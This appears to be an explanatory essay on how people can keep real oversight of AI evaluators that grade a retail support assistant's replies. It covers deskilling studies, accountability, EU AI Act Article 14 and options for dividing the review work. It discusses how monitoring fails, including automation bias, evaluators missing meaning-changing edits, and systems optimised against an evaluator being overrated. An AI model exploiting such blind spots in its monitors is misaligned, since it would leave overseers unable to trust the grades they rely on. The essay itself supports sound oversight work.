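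In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they need to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this now applies to people who oversee AI agents, and adds that newcomers may never acquire the skill.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can point out possible growths while a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the technology was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma,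 a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises critics' serious objections to the study. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. The study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas found per examination didn't fall significantly, although one would expect it to if the doctors had become less skilled.

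A newer trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The less experienced doctors found more while they had AI, but the researchers found no lasting gain or loss after adjusting for differences between patients. With so few doctors, the trial can't rule out a modest effect.

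These doctors still examined every patient themselves. A reviewer who reads only what an evaluator flags gets less practice, so her skill could decline even if theirs didn't.

Checking whether news is real is closer to what the retailer's reviewers do. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge news items over a month, with help from a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer. The chatbot raised their accuracy by 21%. Straight after each session, they were tested on new items without the chatbot, and their accuracy on these tests fell by 15.3% between the start and week four. But their judgements at the beginning of each session, before the chatbot joined in, didn't change significantly. That weakens the evidence for a lasting loss of skill, as does the fact that each test contained only four new items.

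Performance with help can also hide how well people would do without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who asked an AI for help in a logic-puzzle experiment did worse after they lost access to it. Predictions based on their assisted scores were too high. People who reasoned more for themselves improved more, but they chose how much help to request, so effort and motivation may account for part of the difference.

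None of this shows that the retailer's staff will forget how to recognise a refund promise. The danger seems greater in a hospital, where judging a diagnosis takes years of training. The remedy is to have people grade some outputs without help, which adds little work for either organisation because they already need to do this to test the evaluator. If an expert has already settled the verdicts on some of those outputs, the grading also shows whether reviewers are getting worse.

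### Who answers for a verdict

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the customer with the burnt hand that she has no claim, and the evaluator passes the reply. The head of support never read it. The lawyer approved the criteria but didn't judge this reply, and the supplier built the model but didn't choose the criteria. Each can reasonably say that someone else was responsible. Agudo and colleagues observe that people tend to praise a supervised algorithm when it is right and blame its human supervisors when it is wrong. A support agent with 670 flags to clear and no power to change the assistant would be easy to blame.

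It is fairer to make people answer for the decision to rely on the evaluator. The retailer can record who approved the criteria, who tested the evaluator, how many of the passed replies staff read, and who can switch the assistant off. If the lawyer approved an evaluator that nobody had tested on complaints about faulty goods, she should answer for that, even though she never saw the reply. This only works if the people named have the time and authority to do the job.

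*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a tool that keeps part of this record. Every criterion must come from something a person did, such as highlighting a passage, writing a note or making an edit. The retailer could then find out who wrote the refund rule and why, but not whether the evaluator applied it correctly to a particular customer.

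### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The rules could apply to a system that screens job applicants, but probably not to a shop's support assistant.

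The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
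- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely

The article describes automation bias as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

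An AI evaluator could help people meet several of these requirements, for example by pointing out unexpected behaviour, but its approval alone can't satisfy them.

The AI Act's wording on automation bias is fairly weak, since an overseer can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which a warning reduced the bias that people picked up from an AI system. Awareness may therefore help somewhat, though the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses too much on providers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and setting cause the bias. An employer could still give reviewers only ten seconds per case, even if the provider had explained automation bias well.

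These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the listed areas of use. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by the new dates will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14, but it softened a separate duty on staff training. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure it.

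### An evaluator that has never been wrong

Suppose the retailer's evaluator has given the same grade as the head of support on every reply she has graded, and she stops checking them. Does she still have oversight if she can open any conversation, change the criteria and switch the assistant off?

The best argument for "yes" is that oversight consists of abilities, and she still has all of them. A manager who stops checking a deputy whose decisions have always been right still controls the department. If the evaluator keeps agreeing with her, reading more replies would change nothing for customers and would take time from problems that need her attention. She also decided to stop reading them after careful thought, with better evidence than most managers have about their staff.

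The best argument for "no" is that if the evaluator began to miss refund promises next Monday, her dashboard would look the same as if it were still catching them all, and she would not act any differently. She has the power to step in but no way of knowing when to use it. Even if the evaluator never fails, she is relying on luck, because she couldn't tell if it did.

A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If she graded 1,000 replies and 20 of them were bad, an evaluator that catches only 83% of bad replies could still have caught all 20. Her record also covers only the replies the assistant used to write.

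Dietz and colleagues showed that an evaluator that does well on some systems can greatly overrate others. They tested UMBRELA, which judges search results, on 60 search systems from a 2024 research competition. It disagreed with human judges about which system was better in only 8% of pairs. The researchers then used UMBRELA's grades to reorder each system's results. This improved the results by human standards but raised the disagreement to 18% of pairs. UMBRELA gave twelve of the modified systems more than 0.95 out of 1, while the human judges' grades put them between 0.68 and 0.72.

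If the head of support had kept reading, she might have added criteria or reinterpreted old ones, so the evaluator at best matches the judgement she had when she stopped.

She has kept the power to intervene, but she is no longer overseeing the assistant. Every overseer relies on past evidence between checks, which justifies reading far fewer replies but not stopping altogether. Her evidence gets weaker with every change to the assistant, the evaluator or what customers ask about, and she has no plan to renew it. Reading 100 random replies a month, and more after a model change, would take a few hours and restore much of the oversight she gave up.

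### Three divisions of labour

How much oversight people keep depends a good deal on which part of the work they keep. People can write the criteria and audit the results, while the evaluator applies the criteria to every output. Dietz's tool is built for this. An expert reads outputs in random order, without knowing which system wrote them, and highlights or notes the information that matters. She marks each item as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. A language model then rewords her notes in a standard form, but it can't propose criteria of its own. It also shows her which outputs each item would match, so that she can revise any item that matches too much or too little.

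This protects experts from anchoring when they write criteria. But Dietz presents a prototype, without testing whether it leads to better evaluations. The University of New Hampshire's page on choosing an evaluator describes language models as very reliable at matching such items to text, which seems too optimistic for close cases. Chen and colleagues found that evaluators missed about two in three small edits that changed a claim's meaning. So people still need to audit the evaluator's verdicts as well as write its criteria.

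People can instead decide only the cases that an evaluator flags, as MagicSchool's analysts do. Dussert proposes a version in which people decide only when evaluators disagree. If the evaluators' scores are close, the system treats them as reliable and nobody reviews the case.

People can also judge every output themselves, with an evaluator's help. Someone then reads everything and is responsible for each verdict, but they may still defer to the evaluator. Officials who use the RisCanvi risk-assessment tool work in much this way and hardly ever disagree with it. For this arrangement to work, people need to judge each output before they see the evaluator's verdict, and they need enough time to do it properly.

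| | People write criteria and audit | People decide flagged cases | People judge everything with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Low if they audit without seeing verdicts | High, because the queue reveals the verdict | High unless they judge first |
| Unseen failures | Random audits catch large problems but few rare ones | Nobody reads what the evaluator passes | Low, though tired readers miss things |
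| Loss of skill | Audits give regular practice | Practice covers only what the evaluator selects | Low if they judge first |
| Accountability | Clear for criteria and audits, unclear for single verdicts | Clear for flagged cases only | Clear for every verdict |
| Reading time for 10,000 replies | About 3 hours for 100 replies | About 22 hours | About 333 hours |

The retailer's staff would do best to start by writing criteria and auditing random replies, because deciding only flagged cases would leave too many replies unseen. When they have time, they can also review flagged replies about refunds, mixed with passed ones.

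People should judge every conversation in which a customer reports an injury. If one message in 500 reports an injury, people would need to read 20 conversations in every 10,000, which would take about 40 minutes. The retailer should select these conversations by what the customer wrote, whether or not the evaluator flagged the reply. A hospital that sends patients letters about their diagnoses may need a person to judge every letter before it is sent. If it doesn't have enough doctors to judge them all, it should send fewer AI-written letters.
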